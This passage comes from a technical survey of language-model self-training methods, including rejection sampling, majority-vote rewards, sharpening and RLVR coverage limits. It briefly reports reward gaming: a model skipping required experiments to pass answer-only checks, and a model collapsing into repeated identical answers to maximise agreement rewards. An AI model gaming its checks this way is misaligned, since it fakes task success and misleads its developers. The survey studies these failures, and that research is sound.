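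*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) traces this difference to the direction of the KL term. Rejection sampling minimises KL(q ‖ p), which becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to a solution that is common in q. The model therefore has to keep many kinds of correct solution, even if it also gives some wrong answers. RLVR in effect minimises KL(p ‖ q), which heavily penalises wrong answers but only lightly penalises dropping a kind of solution altogether. The researchers tested objectives between these two on proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language. The model trained with an objective close to that of rejection sampling solved the most theorems within 256 attempts, more than the starting model or any reinforcement learning method in the comparison.

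### Why a model's own solutions can teach better than human ones

Fine-tuning on model-written solutions beat fine-tuning on human ones for both PaLM 2 models. Part of the advantage was quantity, since MATH has one human solution per problem and the model could supply up to ten. Singh and colleagues controlled for this by taking about 5,000 questions the model had solved and training on one solution to each, either human or model-written. The model-written solutions still gave better results.

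The researchers suggest that model-written solutions work better for training because they are closer to what the model would write anyway, an argument Zhou and colleagues later made for ExPO. Unlikely tokens dominate the loss, so much of the training on a human solution may go into imitating the writer's style instead of learning the mathematics. Mathematical skill does not explain the difference, because the human solutions were correct and a model that solves 42% of MATH is far below the people who wrote them.

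Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, tested this explanation against the common alternative that models simply write out more detail. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,000 algebra problems from MATH. It scored 18.5% before training, 20.6% after training on human solutions and 30.2% after training on solutions from GPT-4. Asking GPT-4 to work step by step made its solutions over a third longer, but training on them gave only 23.9%. Detailed GPT-4 rewrites of the human solutions were longer still and gave 22.3%. Mistral also had lower perplexity on model-written solutions, meaning that it assigned their wording higher probability, even when a different model had written them.

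Unfamiliar text can also damage other skills. Training Mistral on human explanations of common-sense questions lowered its GSM8K score from 41.3% to 25.8%, while training it on GPT-4's explanations of the same questions raised the score to 46.2%. GPT-4 is much stronger than Mistral, so better reasoning in its explanations could explain part of these differences, but not the PaLM 2-L result, because that model learned from its own solutions.

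People have also tried to write demonstrations that look more like a model's reasoning. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) describes several rounds of revising human solutions until they averaged about 3,000 tokens and recorded the writers' thinking. Models trained on them were still much less accurate than models trained on reasoning traces from a model. The paper suggests two causes, the small dataset and the variation in style between writers.

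However, PaLM 2-S learned more from PaLM 2-L's solutions than from its own. Singh and colleagues think this is because PaLM 2-L had solved more of the training problems. The familiar wording of a model's own solutions helps only on problems the model has solved.

In both studies, people still supplied the problems and the means of checking answers. They also wrote the worked examples in PaLM 2's prompts, and Yuan and colleagues started from GSM8K's human-written solutions. Yuan and colleagues tried generating new questions automatically, with little or no benefit. They observe that a good student can solve hundreds of word problems a day but would struggle to invent varied and instructive ones.

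### Rejection sampling in 2026

Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods for training models on preferences. Developers now often combine it with reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for agents that act in the physical world, describes using it between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage writes four responses to each question, and another model rejects those with poor reasoning. The developers favour questions on which the remaining responses agree. They then train a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the selected responses and use that copy to start the second stage.

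*Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) applied the method to tasks that take many steps. Its 27 families of tasks include finding a fault in a circuit and finding a counterfeit coin among genuine ones. The model chooses experiments within a budget and then commits to an answer, which a program checks against the hidden truth. In each round, a 9-billion-parameter model attempted the tasks and then trained on its successful episodes. Lorup calls this expert iteration, although it involves no search.

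On the twelve families of discovery tasks used in training, success rose from 9.0% to 10.3% after three rounds and to 14.8% after four more. The later rounds also included some successful episodes from two stronger models, so the final figure does not reflect self-training alone. Part of the gain came from following the required format more often. In the family that improved most, the original model had ended 59% of its episodes with an invalid action. Success on the other eleven families rose by 3.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 5.9).

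On three discovery families that Lorup kept out of training, success rose from 8.3% to 16.7%. All of this gain came from two of the families, so it is uncertain whether it would carry over to others. A lighter version of the method with a 27-billion-parameter model, using only the model's own episodes, improved results on the twelve families used in training by 1.9 points, which could easily be chance.

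The model's starting ability largely determined where it could improve. It improved in all ten discovery families where it had succeeded at least once, though several gains were too small to distinguish from chance. In each of the five families where it had never succeeded, it gained at most one successful episode. Practicing on easier levels did not always help. In one family, the model learned to solve three quarters of the easiest tasks but still solved none at the levels used for testing.

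Checking only the final answer also rewarded the model for skipping experiments. Some tasks ask about the joint effect of two causes, which the model should measure by intervening in the system. The model answered 5 of 23 such tasks from passive observation alone before training, and 19 of 24 after. Estimates made this way are close enough to pass only 7% to 16% of the time, but the model rarely succeeded by intervening either, so estimates that passed by luck could make up a large share of its training data. Lorup recommends also checking that the model ran the relevant experiment.

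### Using the failed attempts

Rejection sampling discards every wrong attempt, including near misses. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) puts some of them back into the demonstrations. Its method, TrajFusion, joins one or more wrong attempts to a correct solution and adds a short fixed comment after each wrong attempt to mark the change of direction. The model then trains on the whole text with the usual loss.

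The number of wrong attempts in a demonstration is proportional to r × u, up to a fixed maximum, where r is the share of attempts that failed and u is the number of different wrong answers among them. If 8 of 16 attempts fail, r × u is 2 when they give four different answers and 0.5 when they all give the same one, because repeating one mistake adds little. Problems with no failures get an ordinary demonstration.

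The attempts came from a separate teacher, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. With 15,000 training problems, LLaMA3-8B averaged 34.0% on six mathematics tests with TrajFusion and 27.9% with plain rejection sampling. With 100,000 problems, the average gain shrank to about 2.5 points, though it was larger on olympiad problems (14.5% to 20.2%) than on GSM8K (76.9% to 77.3%), where solutions are short. The variety of the mistakes mattered as well as their number. With the same average number of wrong attempts per demonstration, the model scored 43.2% on MATH when the attempts had different wrong answers and 40.7% when they shared the most common wrong answer.

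The trained model also learns to write wrong attempts and then correct them, so it may get several tries within one response. Its responses were longer than the ordinary model's early in training, although they became shorter later. The comparison does not hold response length fixed, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from better reasoning and how much from extra tries. TrajFusion also needs a correct solution to end each demonstration, and Deng and colleagues left out every problem that the teacher failed in all 16 attempts.

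## Self-training with the model as its own judge

A developer who has no answer key for rejection sampling can still compare a model's responses with one another, since right answers tend to agree more often than wrong ones. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) had models answer each question several times and took the most common answer. This majority vote raised accuracy on arithmetic and common-sense questions without any training, and the paper suggested using the vote to produce data for fine-tuning.

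### PaLM trained on its own majority vote

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, tried this with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The model wrote 32 responses to each training question. The researchers then fine-tuned it on every response that ended in the most common answer for that question, whether or not that answer was right.

| Test | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | Majority vote, before | Majority vote, after |
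|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 56.5% | 73.5% | 74.4% | 82.1% |
| DROP (reading with numbers) | 70.6% | 76.2% | 78.2% | 83.0% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 86.4% | 93.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% |
| ANLI-A3 (whether one text implies another) | 60.6% | 67.3% | 63.4% | 67.9% |

On GSM8K, the trained model did about as well in one attempt as the original model had done with a vote over 32 attempts. Much of the gain therefore came from teaching the model to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting. Voting also became more accurate after training, so training on some questions must have helped with others. Accuracy also rose on six other tests whose questions the model had not trained on.

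Wrong majorities did little damage because they were usually small. A right answer shared by 28 of 32 responses supplies 28 demonstrations, while a wrong answer that wins with nine supplies only nine. People still wrote the questions and the worked examples in the prompt. When the model also wrote the questions, starting from ten real ones, single-attempt accuracy reached 66.2%.

### Sharpening

A result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, implies that no amount of reworking a model's own output can add information about the right answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that the gains come from knowledge the model already has but does not use when it writes. Their theory starts from a self-reward, r_self(y | x), which is a score that the base model itself gives to response y. It could be the model's verdict when asked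 to grade the response, or the share of its samples that reach the same answer, which gives the majority vote. Sharpening is any training that moves probability toward the responses with the highest self-reward:

π̂(x) ≈ argmax_y r_self(y | x)

Their proofs use the simplest self-reward, the log-probability that the base model gives to the whole response. Greedy decoding can miss the model's most probable response. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a response of probability 0.30, while the best response starting with B has probability 0.36. Finding the most probable long response can be computationally intractable, but calculating the probability of a given response is easy. Training can shift probability toward the base model's most probable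 response. It doesn't have to shift all of it, because greedy decoding always finds a response that has more than half of the probability.

The difficulty of sharpening depends on how often the base model already writes its most probable response, y*. The paper measures this with a coverage coefficient, averaged over prompts:

C_cov = E[ 1 / π_base(y* | x) ]

If the model writes y* once in 100 attempts on every prompt, C_cov is 100. If it writes y* once in 2 attempts on half of the prompts and once in 1,000 attempts on the other half, C_cov is 501, and the harder half contributes 500 of that.

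Suppose a developer draws N responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest self-reward and fine-tunes on the results. The paper proves that this succeeds on all but a share ε of prompts with a total number of samples of about

C_cov · log|Π| / (δ ε²)

Here |Π| is the number of models that training could produce, and δ is the total probability that the trained model may still assign to responses other than y*. The proof assumes that one of those models can reproduce best-of-N selection. If δ is fixed, any method that only samples responses and observes their probabilities needs almost as many samples in the worst case. If the best response is one-tenth as likely, learning it takes ten times as many samples.

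Online exploration can reduce the number of samples needed. Like RLVR, it keeps sampling from the latest version of the model, but it adds a bonus for trying unfamiliar responses. The number of samples then depends on how well the scores of some responses predict the scores of others. In a simple case, each score is a weighted sum of d known features. A learner that has estimated the d weights can predict which unseen responses will score well and steer toward them instead of waiting to draw one by chance. The number of samples grows only polynomially with d, whereas fine-tuning on kept samples can need exponentially many. The guarantee requires the best response to be more probable than the runner-up by a fixed ratio, and real language models may not have such simple structure. Exploration also still targets the response that the base model rates highest, which may be wrong.

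Fine-tuning on the most probable of 50 responses raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% on MATH and 2% on GSM8K, relative to greedy decoding. These figures are from the best point in each training run, so they somewhat overstate the gains. Choosing by probability also favours short responses, which lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K as the number of samples grew.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, found a task on which this self-reward did not help. They trained a small model to predict the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices and had it search for 50 candidate answers to each problem. At least one candidate was accurate to within 1% for 60.4% of the matrices, but the model's most probable candidate was that accurate for only 19.2%. Greedy decoding did slightly better, at 20.2%.

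### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's judgement is worth before any training takes place. If f is the model that writes the responses, g is the judge and J is accuracy, then

gap(f, g) = J(f after filtering by g) − J(f)

In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. The relative gap divides the improvement on each question by the room for improvement. For example, a rise from 60% to 70% is a quarter of the possible 40-point gain.

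The researchers drew 128 responses per question from pretrained models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, and asked the models to judge them. When a judge gave its reasons and then a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap on mathematics grew steadily with pretraining compute. The researchers conjecture that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to the gap. The smallest models had a gap of zero or less with nearly every judging method, although they could solve some of the problems. When different models were paired, the gap widened with a stronger judge and narrowed with a stronger writer, because a stronger writer's mistakes are harder to detect.

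The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions it was below one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model, including the largest, which answered 41% correctly. Checking who won a prize takes the same knowledge as naming the winner. On 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, only models with about 70 billion parameters had a substantial gap, even though checking a grid is much easier than filling one in. Filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B from 9% to 26%, while the 7B model gained nothing. The paper's suggested explanation is that models had seen many examples of checked mathematics in pretraining but few of checked Sudoku.

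Song and colleagues then repeated the loop on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, perhaps because the judge rejected rare correct answers. Part of the first round's gain in accuracy came from the smaller models learning to put the answer in the required format. Comparing only accuracy before and after training would not have distinguished this from better reasoning.

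### An imperfect judge, worked through

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and its judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 responses, the judge accepts 27 of the 30 right ones and 21 of the 70 wrong ones, so 56% of the kept set is right. If the model learns to reproduce that mixture, a second round raises the share to 79% and a third to 92%. With p for the share of right answers, a for the judge's acceptance rate on right answers and b for its rate on wrong ones, each round gives

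p′ / (1 − p′) = (a / b) · p / (1 − p)

When the judge accepts right answers three times as often as wrong ones, the odds of a right answer triple each round. If it accepts both equally often, the odds don't improve, however many rounds the developer runs.

This calculation assumes that the model copies the kept mixture exactly, that the judge's acceptance rates never change, that every wrong answer is equally likely to pass, and that the model has the same 30% chance on every question. If the model instead always solves 30% of the questions and never solves the others, the kept set is still 56% right, but only because the filter has discarded a larger share of the responses to the questions the model never solves. The model's accuracy stays at 30% after training.

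The third assumption matters just as much. Suppose one mistake makes up 20 of the 70 wrong responses and the judge always accepts it, but accepts only 2% of the other 50. The judge still accepts 30% of wrong answers overall, and the set kept after the first round is still 56% right, so a developer who looked only at that round could not tell this judge from the earlier one. But the judge accepts this mistake more often than the right answer, so the share of right answers falls to 55% in the second round. After twelve rounds the model is slightly worse than when it started, and after twenty it is right only 15% of the time.

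A model that judges its own work is likely to favour certain wrong answers, because the misconception that produces a mistake can also make the mistake look right. Majority voting is an extreme case because it accepts every copy of the most common answer and rejects everything else. A model that answers a question correctly 30% of the time therefore improves only if no single wrong answer is more common than that.

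### Majority-vote training on newer models

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the majority vote as a reward for reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 responses to each problem and received a reward for each one that matched the current majority. When the model trained on MATH or on past AIME problems, its peak accuracy on other competitions was about double the base model's and matched the peak from training with the true answers.

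On DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model ended up writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem, which earns the maximum reward because the answers always agree. Stopping early keeps the peak accuracy, but choosing when to stop requires a small set of problems with known answers.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tuned five rewards based on a model's confidence or its agreement with itself. Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, and rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition.

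The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases the model kept its initial answer, right or wrong, and became more certain of it, as the sharpening theory predicts. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

Training a model on wrong answers can still improve its accuracy on other problems. He et al. chose 32 problems on which almost every majority answer was wrong, and training on them raised accuracy on two competition tests. They attribute the gain to greater confidence carrying over to other problems, including many where the model's preferred answer is right. A better test score is therefore weak evidence that the model trained on correct answers.

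The number of problems turned out to be important. Over the same 600 steps, training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this as a race. Some parameters affect only one problem, and they settle the model on its preferred answer to that problem. Others push all answers the same way, for example toward a favourite number. With N problems, each problem's own parameters get 1/N of the training signal, while the shared ones collect signal from every problem. A larger N therefore gives a shared bias more time to grow before the individual answers settle. In Ding's simplified model, collapse begins at about

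N_c ≈ ln(1/s) / (λ² G)

problems, where s is the initial size of the shared bias, λ is how strongly the shared parameters affect each answer, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. Simulations matched this formula. In a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. The theory was less successful at predicting which individual runs of that network would collapse. A bonus for varied answers stopped the model from giving one answer to everything, but another shared pattern took over and accuracy still suffered.

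*Dual Consensus* (2026) proposes a second stage of voting to offset wrong majorities. He and colleagues got better results by replacing the reward with an explicit check. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, they asked the model whether each of its own expressions was correct. The instruction-trained Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to over 80%. In one run, the model's judgements became less accurate around step 200, as training began to exploit their errors, but then recovered. Countdown suits this method because checking an expression takes only simple arithmetic. These experiments all used small models, and Song's results suggest that larger ones would be better judges.

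### Training with no judge

A model trained on its own unfiltered responses can at best reproduce itself exactly. In practice it learns from a limited sample and loses whatever the sample misses. A phrase that a model writes once in 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, and a successor trained only on that sample may never write it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this decline model collapse. Rare events disappear first, and later the model's output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. Shumailov and colleagues prove that in the simplest mathematical case, where each generation copies its sample exactly, the process always ends with a single outcome repeated forever.

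The experiment started with OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. Each generation of the model then wrote a dataset of the same size, on which the next generation trained. When none of the original text was kept, later generations became worse at predicting real articles. They wrote more of the text to which the first model assigned the highest probability, along with some that it would never have written. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the decline was minor.

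*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) replies that collapse comes from discarding the real data. In its experiments, collapse did not occur when each round's output was added to the existing data. If every batch is the same size, human text, including its rare events, still makes up one-eleventh of the training set after ten rounds of accumulation, whereas replacement leaves none. Keeping old data prevents decline, but it doesn't make a model better than its predecessor.

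Feng and colleagues showed that a filter can do that even if it makes many mistakes. They analysed a classifier that learns to sort examples into two classes from labels written by another model. With unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfect as long as the share of wrong labels before filtering is below

p* = 1 / (1 + b/a)

where a and b are the judge's acceptance rates, as before. This is the point at which exactly half of the kept labels are right. For the judge in the worked example, p* is 75%, so a 70% error rate is just low enough. The classifier ends up better than the kept set it learned from because it fits one simple rule to all the examples, and scattered errors cancel out. Above the threshold, it learns the opposite of the truth.

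The eigenvalue task gave a less extreme version of this result. A model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the model that generated them, which was trained on 200,000 correct examples. Filtering with a perfect checker nearly doubled accuracy. The new model outperformed the generator once p* reached about 0.65, which corresponds to a checker that accepts every right answer and about 54% of wrong ones.

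A more capable model is not always a better judge. On news summaries written by Llama 2, selection by Llama 3 did no better than random selection, although Llama 3 wrote better summaries itself. When Llama 2 selected its own summaries by the probability it assigned them, training on these improved it. Feng and colleagues attribute this improvement partly to the articles, which came from a much larger pool than Llama 2 had originally trained on and so added new human-written text to its training.

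### What a closed loop can and cannot add

The data-processing inequality limits the information that self-training can add, but a model can also fail because it hasn't done enough computation. A Sudoku puzzle's solution follows from the rules and the given digits, so a model that knows the rules needs only the computation to apply them. Self-training can do that computation during training and store the results in the model's weights. This is how PaLM came to answer about as well in one attempt as it previously had with 32. The trained model can therefore do better on single attempts than the model that supplied its demonstrations.

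The loop cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, or correct a mistake that the model rates above the right answer. The judge's accuracy limits the result, and more training can make the model worse because it also reinforces the errors that the judge accepts. Preventing this usually takes some outside information, but a little can be enough. Shafayat and colleagues used a few problems with known answers to decide when to stop training.

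## The dispute over whether the base model sets the limit

Checking answers against an answer key or unit tests avoids the errors a model makes when it judges its own work, but the base model's coverage may still limit every later version. Most tests of this idea use models trained with RLVR, many of which are public, as are their base models.

### Base models overtake when they get more attempts

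Yue and colleagues compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, coding and questions about images. For mathematics they mainly used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. Most of the RLVR versions had been trained on GSM8K and MATH, with a reward only for a correct final answer. The researchers gave both versions of each model the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled up to 128 or 1,024 answers to each test problem.

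The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then pulled ahead on all six mathematics tests. On Minerva, a test with many physics questions, the 32B base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. The coding and image tests showed the same pattern.

Almost all the problems that a model solved after training were ones it could already solve. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a batch of 51 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, of which the starting model had also solved 19. The trained model failed on four others that the starting model had solved.

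In a separate run, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on both these and 821 new ones:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

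Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only three on the new ones, so by then the model was mostly learning the training problems themselves. Most of the narrowing also happened in this period. Early in training, the narrowing was slight and depended on the algorithm. Of the six RLVR algorithms compared, one left pass@256 about half a point above the base model's on both sets.

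By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces scored above the base model at every k. Yue and his co-authors conclude that a teacher can add new ways of reasoning, while current RLVR only makes the base model use its existing ones more reliably.

### Lucky guesses and predictable solutions

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind every correct answer to the hardest GSM8K problems, those the model solved in less than 5% of attempts. The base and trained models had each solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23.

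On AIME, 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. To limit the effect of guessing, the researchers removed the 12 of 30 AIME 2024 problems that the base model occasionally got right without writing any reasoning. The base model still overtook the trained one on the other 18. It produced a sound solution to five of the six hardest problems it solved, excluding one unclear case. The evidence that its correct answers were not due to luck is good for GSM8K but thin for AIME.

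A further test measured whether the base model would be likely to write the trained model's solutions. It used perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

Here T is the number of tokens in the response. A perplexity of 1.25 means the model gave each token a probability of about 0.8 on average. The researchers sampled 16 responses from each model for each of two AIME problems. The base model assigned the trained model's responses about the same perplexity as the most predictable of its own responses.

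Two problems are a very small sample. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so it can hide a rare step. If one token in a 1,000-token response has a probability of one in a million, it raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, but it makes the whole response a million times less likely. A response can therefore have low perplexity because most of its wording is likely under the base model, even if the model would rarely produce the key idea.

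### Why coverage can shrink

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm that trained most of these models, draws a group of responses to each problem and gives each one a weight, called its advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The reward r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. If two of eight responses are right, each right one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Rejection sampling in effect gives right responses a weight of 1 and wrong ones 0. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes RLVR as a reweighted form of supervised fine-tuning.

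They also calculate what one update does to the model's choice of a token. The model gives each possible token a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities, π. If it samples token v, the scores change by

Δz_v = η · A · (1 − π(v))

Δz_u = −η · A · π(u), for every other token u

where η is the size of the training step. Rewarding one token therefore lowers the scores of all the others, including those that would also have led to a right answer. Suppose two correct approaches start out equally likely, and the first group happens to contain only one of them. Training makes that approach more likely, so the next group is more likely to contain it again, and the other may gradually disappear. By contrast, lowering the score of a wrong choice makes all the alternatives more likely. When Yao and colleagues trained only on the responses with negative weights, accuracy rose competitively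 and the model kept most of its variety.

Loops that train on kept demonstrations also reinforce only what the model has written, so the evidence for a coverage limit applies to them. The evidence for narrowing applies less readily, because rejection sampling freezes the model for a whole round. An early lucky success therefore cannot crowd out other solutions within that round. ReST-EM also showed no narrowing.

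Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt per problem, at 40.8% to fine-tuning's 36.0%. With 256 attempts, fine-tuning reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and DAPO 55.2%. Across six tests, fine-tuning never reduced the number of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts, while DAPO reduced it on four. These results are weaker evidence about self-training if a stronger teacher wrote the fine-tuning solutions, because such solutions would widen coverage by themselves.

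### How many attempts count as "already able"

A language model never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so every finite text, including every correct proof, has some probability under every model. In that strict sense, training can never add a solution, and the claim that the base model already contained it is trivially true.

The claim that the base model sets the limit is meaningful only for a given number of attempts. Wu and colleagues call a problem accessible if the model's chance of solving it in one attempt, s, is above a chosen threshold. If 1,024 attempts all fail, s is probably below about 0.3%, but it could be one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

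This matters most for long tasks. Suppose a solution takes 30 steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the problem about once in 4.5 million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves the problem 21% of the time, even though training has only made existing steps more reliable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that RLVR improves small steps the model can already do and thereby builds long chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. On this view, the base model limits which steps are available but has much less effect on which combinations of them the trained model can complete.

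In the tests by Yue and colleagues, the base models caught up within 1,024 attempts, which is few enough for a developer to run, so the result holds for those problems. It doesn't show that a base model could catch up on problems that need much longer chains of correct steps.

### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that lucky guesses inflate the base model's results on hard mathematics. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. A model that reaches the right answer in three of 1,024 attempts, all with faulty reasoning, passes under pass@1024 but fails under CoT-Pass@1024. An 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek judged the reasoning in each response several times.

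They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that other researchers had trained with DAPO on 17,000 mathematics problems. Under ordinary pass@K, the base model caught up, as in the earlier study. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorised the answers.

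The other tests did not show such a gap. On the two easier tests, the base model could already solve most problems with enough attempts. On Minerva, where Yue's group had found the 9-point deficit, the trained model showed no improvement even when the reasoning was scored. Wen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between Minerva, which has physics questions and free-form answers, and the training problems, which were pure mathematics with whole-number answers.

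The AIME result depends on the judge, which might favour the trained model's more orderly style, and at K = 1,024 a single verdict can determine whether a problem counts as solved. The researchers read examples in which the judge had rejected all of the base model's correct answers, and they agreed with the rejections. The earlier hand check found mostly sound reasoning, but it covered only six AIME problems and a smaller model, so it is only weak evidence against their judgement.

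Their coding evidence needs no such judge because a model is unlikely to pass every unit test by luck. AceReason-Nemotron-7B, a model trained with RLVR, beat its starting model at K up to 1,024 on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. On the same benchmark, Yue's group had found that starting models overtook models trained differently, so RLVR does not automatically cause narrowing.

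The paper also explains how rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Let p be the share of responses with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the same chance for unsound reasoning. In a large group, the average advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is greater than β, training favours sound reasoning. Rejection sampling benefits in the same way, since α and β act like an imperfect judge's acceptance rates on right and wrong work. But if p is zero, there is no sound reasoning to reinforce, so the argument does not show that training can get past the base model's coverage. Even after 400 steps, about 30% of the correct answers to a typical fully learned problem still came with faulty reasoning.

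Wen's group then fine-tuned the original Qwen2.5-32B on the trained model's responses, which nearly reproduced the trained model's accuracy, both on one attempt and on many. One round of fine-tuning on the original model's own responses, filtered for correct answers, reduced guessing but helped less. Fine-tuning on the responses of a model trained with RLVR can therefore pass on its gains with a fraction of the compute that RLVR requires.

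### Longer training and larger groups

The studies that found narrowing may have stopped training too soon. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a method from NVIDIA, trains a model with 1.5 billion parameters for thousands of steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction-following and logic puzzles. Its developers argued that this training expands what the model can solve. Yao's group offers a possible explanation. At first, training reinforces the successes the model samples most often. Once those are almost certain, their probability can barely rise further, and a better but rarer choice can start to become more probable.

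Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, tested this using 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the test. Of 3,404 questions, ProRL's second version solved 48 that its starting model had failed, but it failed 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the surplus of losses is probably real.

Only nine of the 48 gains were in mathematics. On one set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL's first version kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested. On puzzles about counting legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% on the first attempt but trailed by 30% to 40% after 1,024.

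ProRL stops improving after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) restarted progress by drawing 512 responses to each problem instead of 16. Its analysis separates the effect of the responses in the group from the effect of those outside it. The responses in the group always help, because training makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Correct options outside the group can lose probability, but a larger group leaves out fewer of them. An option with a 1% chance is missing from 85% of groups of 16 but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. In a simulation with very large groups, no correct option lost probability.

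This suggests that part of the apparent limit comes from using small groups of samples. However, the analysis covers only a single update to a single choice of token, and more samples help only with solutions common enough to turn up. A solution with a one-in-a-million chance per sample would almost never appear in a group of 16 or even 512.

### Problems that the base model fails 1,024 times

Base models can solve nearly every problem on many standard tests given enough attempts, which leaves little room to observe an expansion in what they can solve. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, built a test from problems that models fail even with many attempts. They began with 53,682 competition-style problems, removed those with ambiguous answer formats, and kept those that a distilled 7B model had failed 16 times. They sampled from these and used stronger models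 to confirm the answer key. They then gave 21 open models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, 1,024 attempts at each remaining problem. On 181 problems, at least one model failed every attempt, and on 41 of these, all 11 base models in the group did. The problems are not especially hard for people, with a median difficulty of about 4 out of 10.

For each trained model, the researchers took the problems its own base model had failed and measured how many it could now solve within 1,024 attempts:

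| Model | Training after the base model | Problems the base model failed | Share now solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | RLVR | 115 | 5.2% |
| ProRL, first version, 1.5B | RLVR | 115 | 7.8% |
| ProRL, second version, 1.5B | RLVR | 115 | 9.6% |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | RLVR | 99 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation from a stronger model | 112 | 58.9% |
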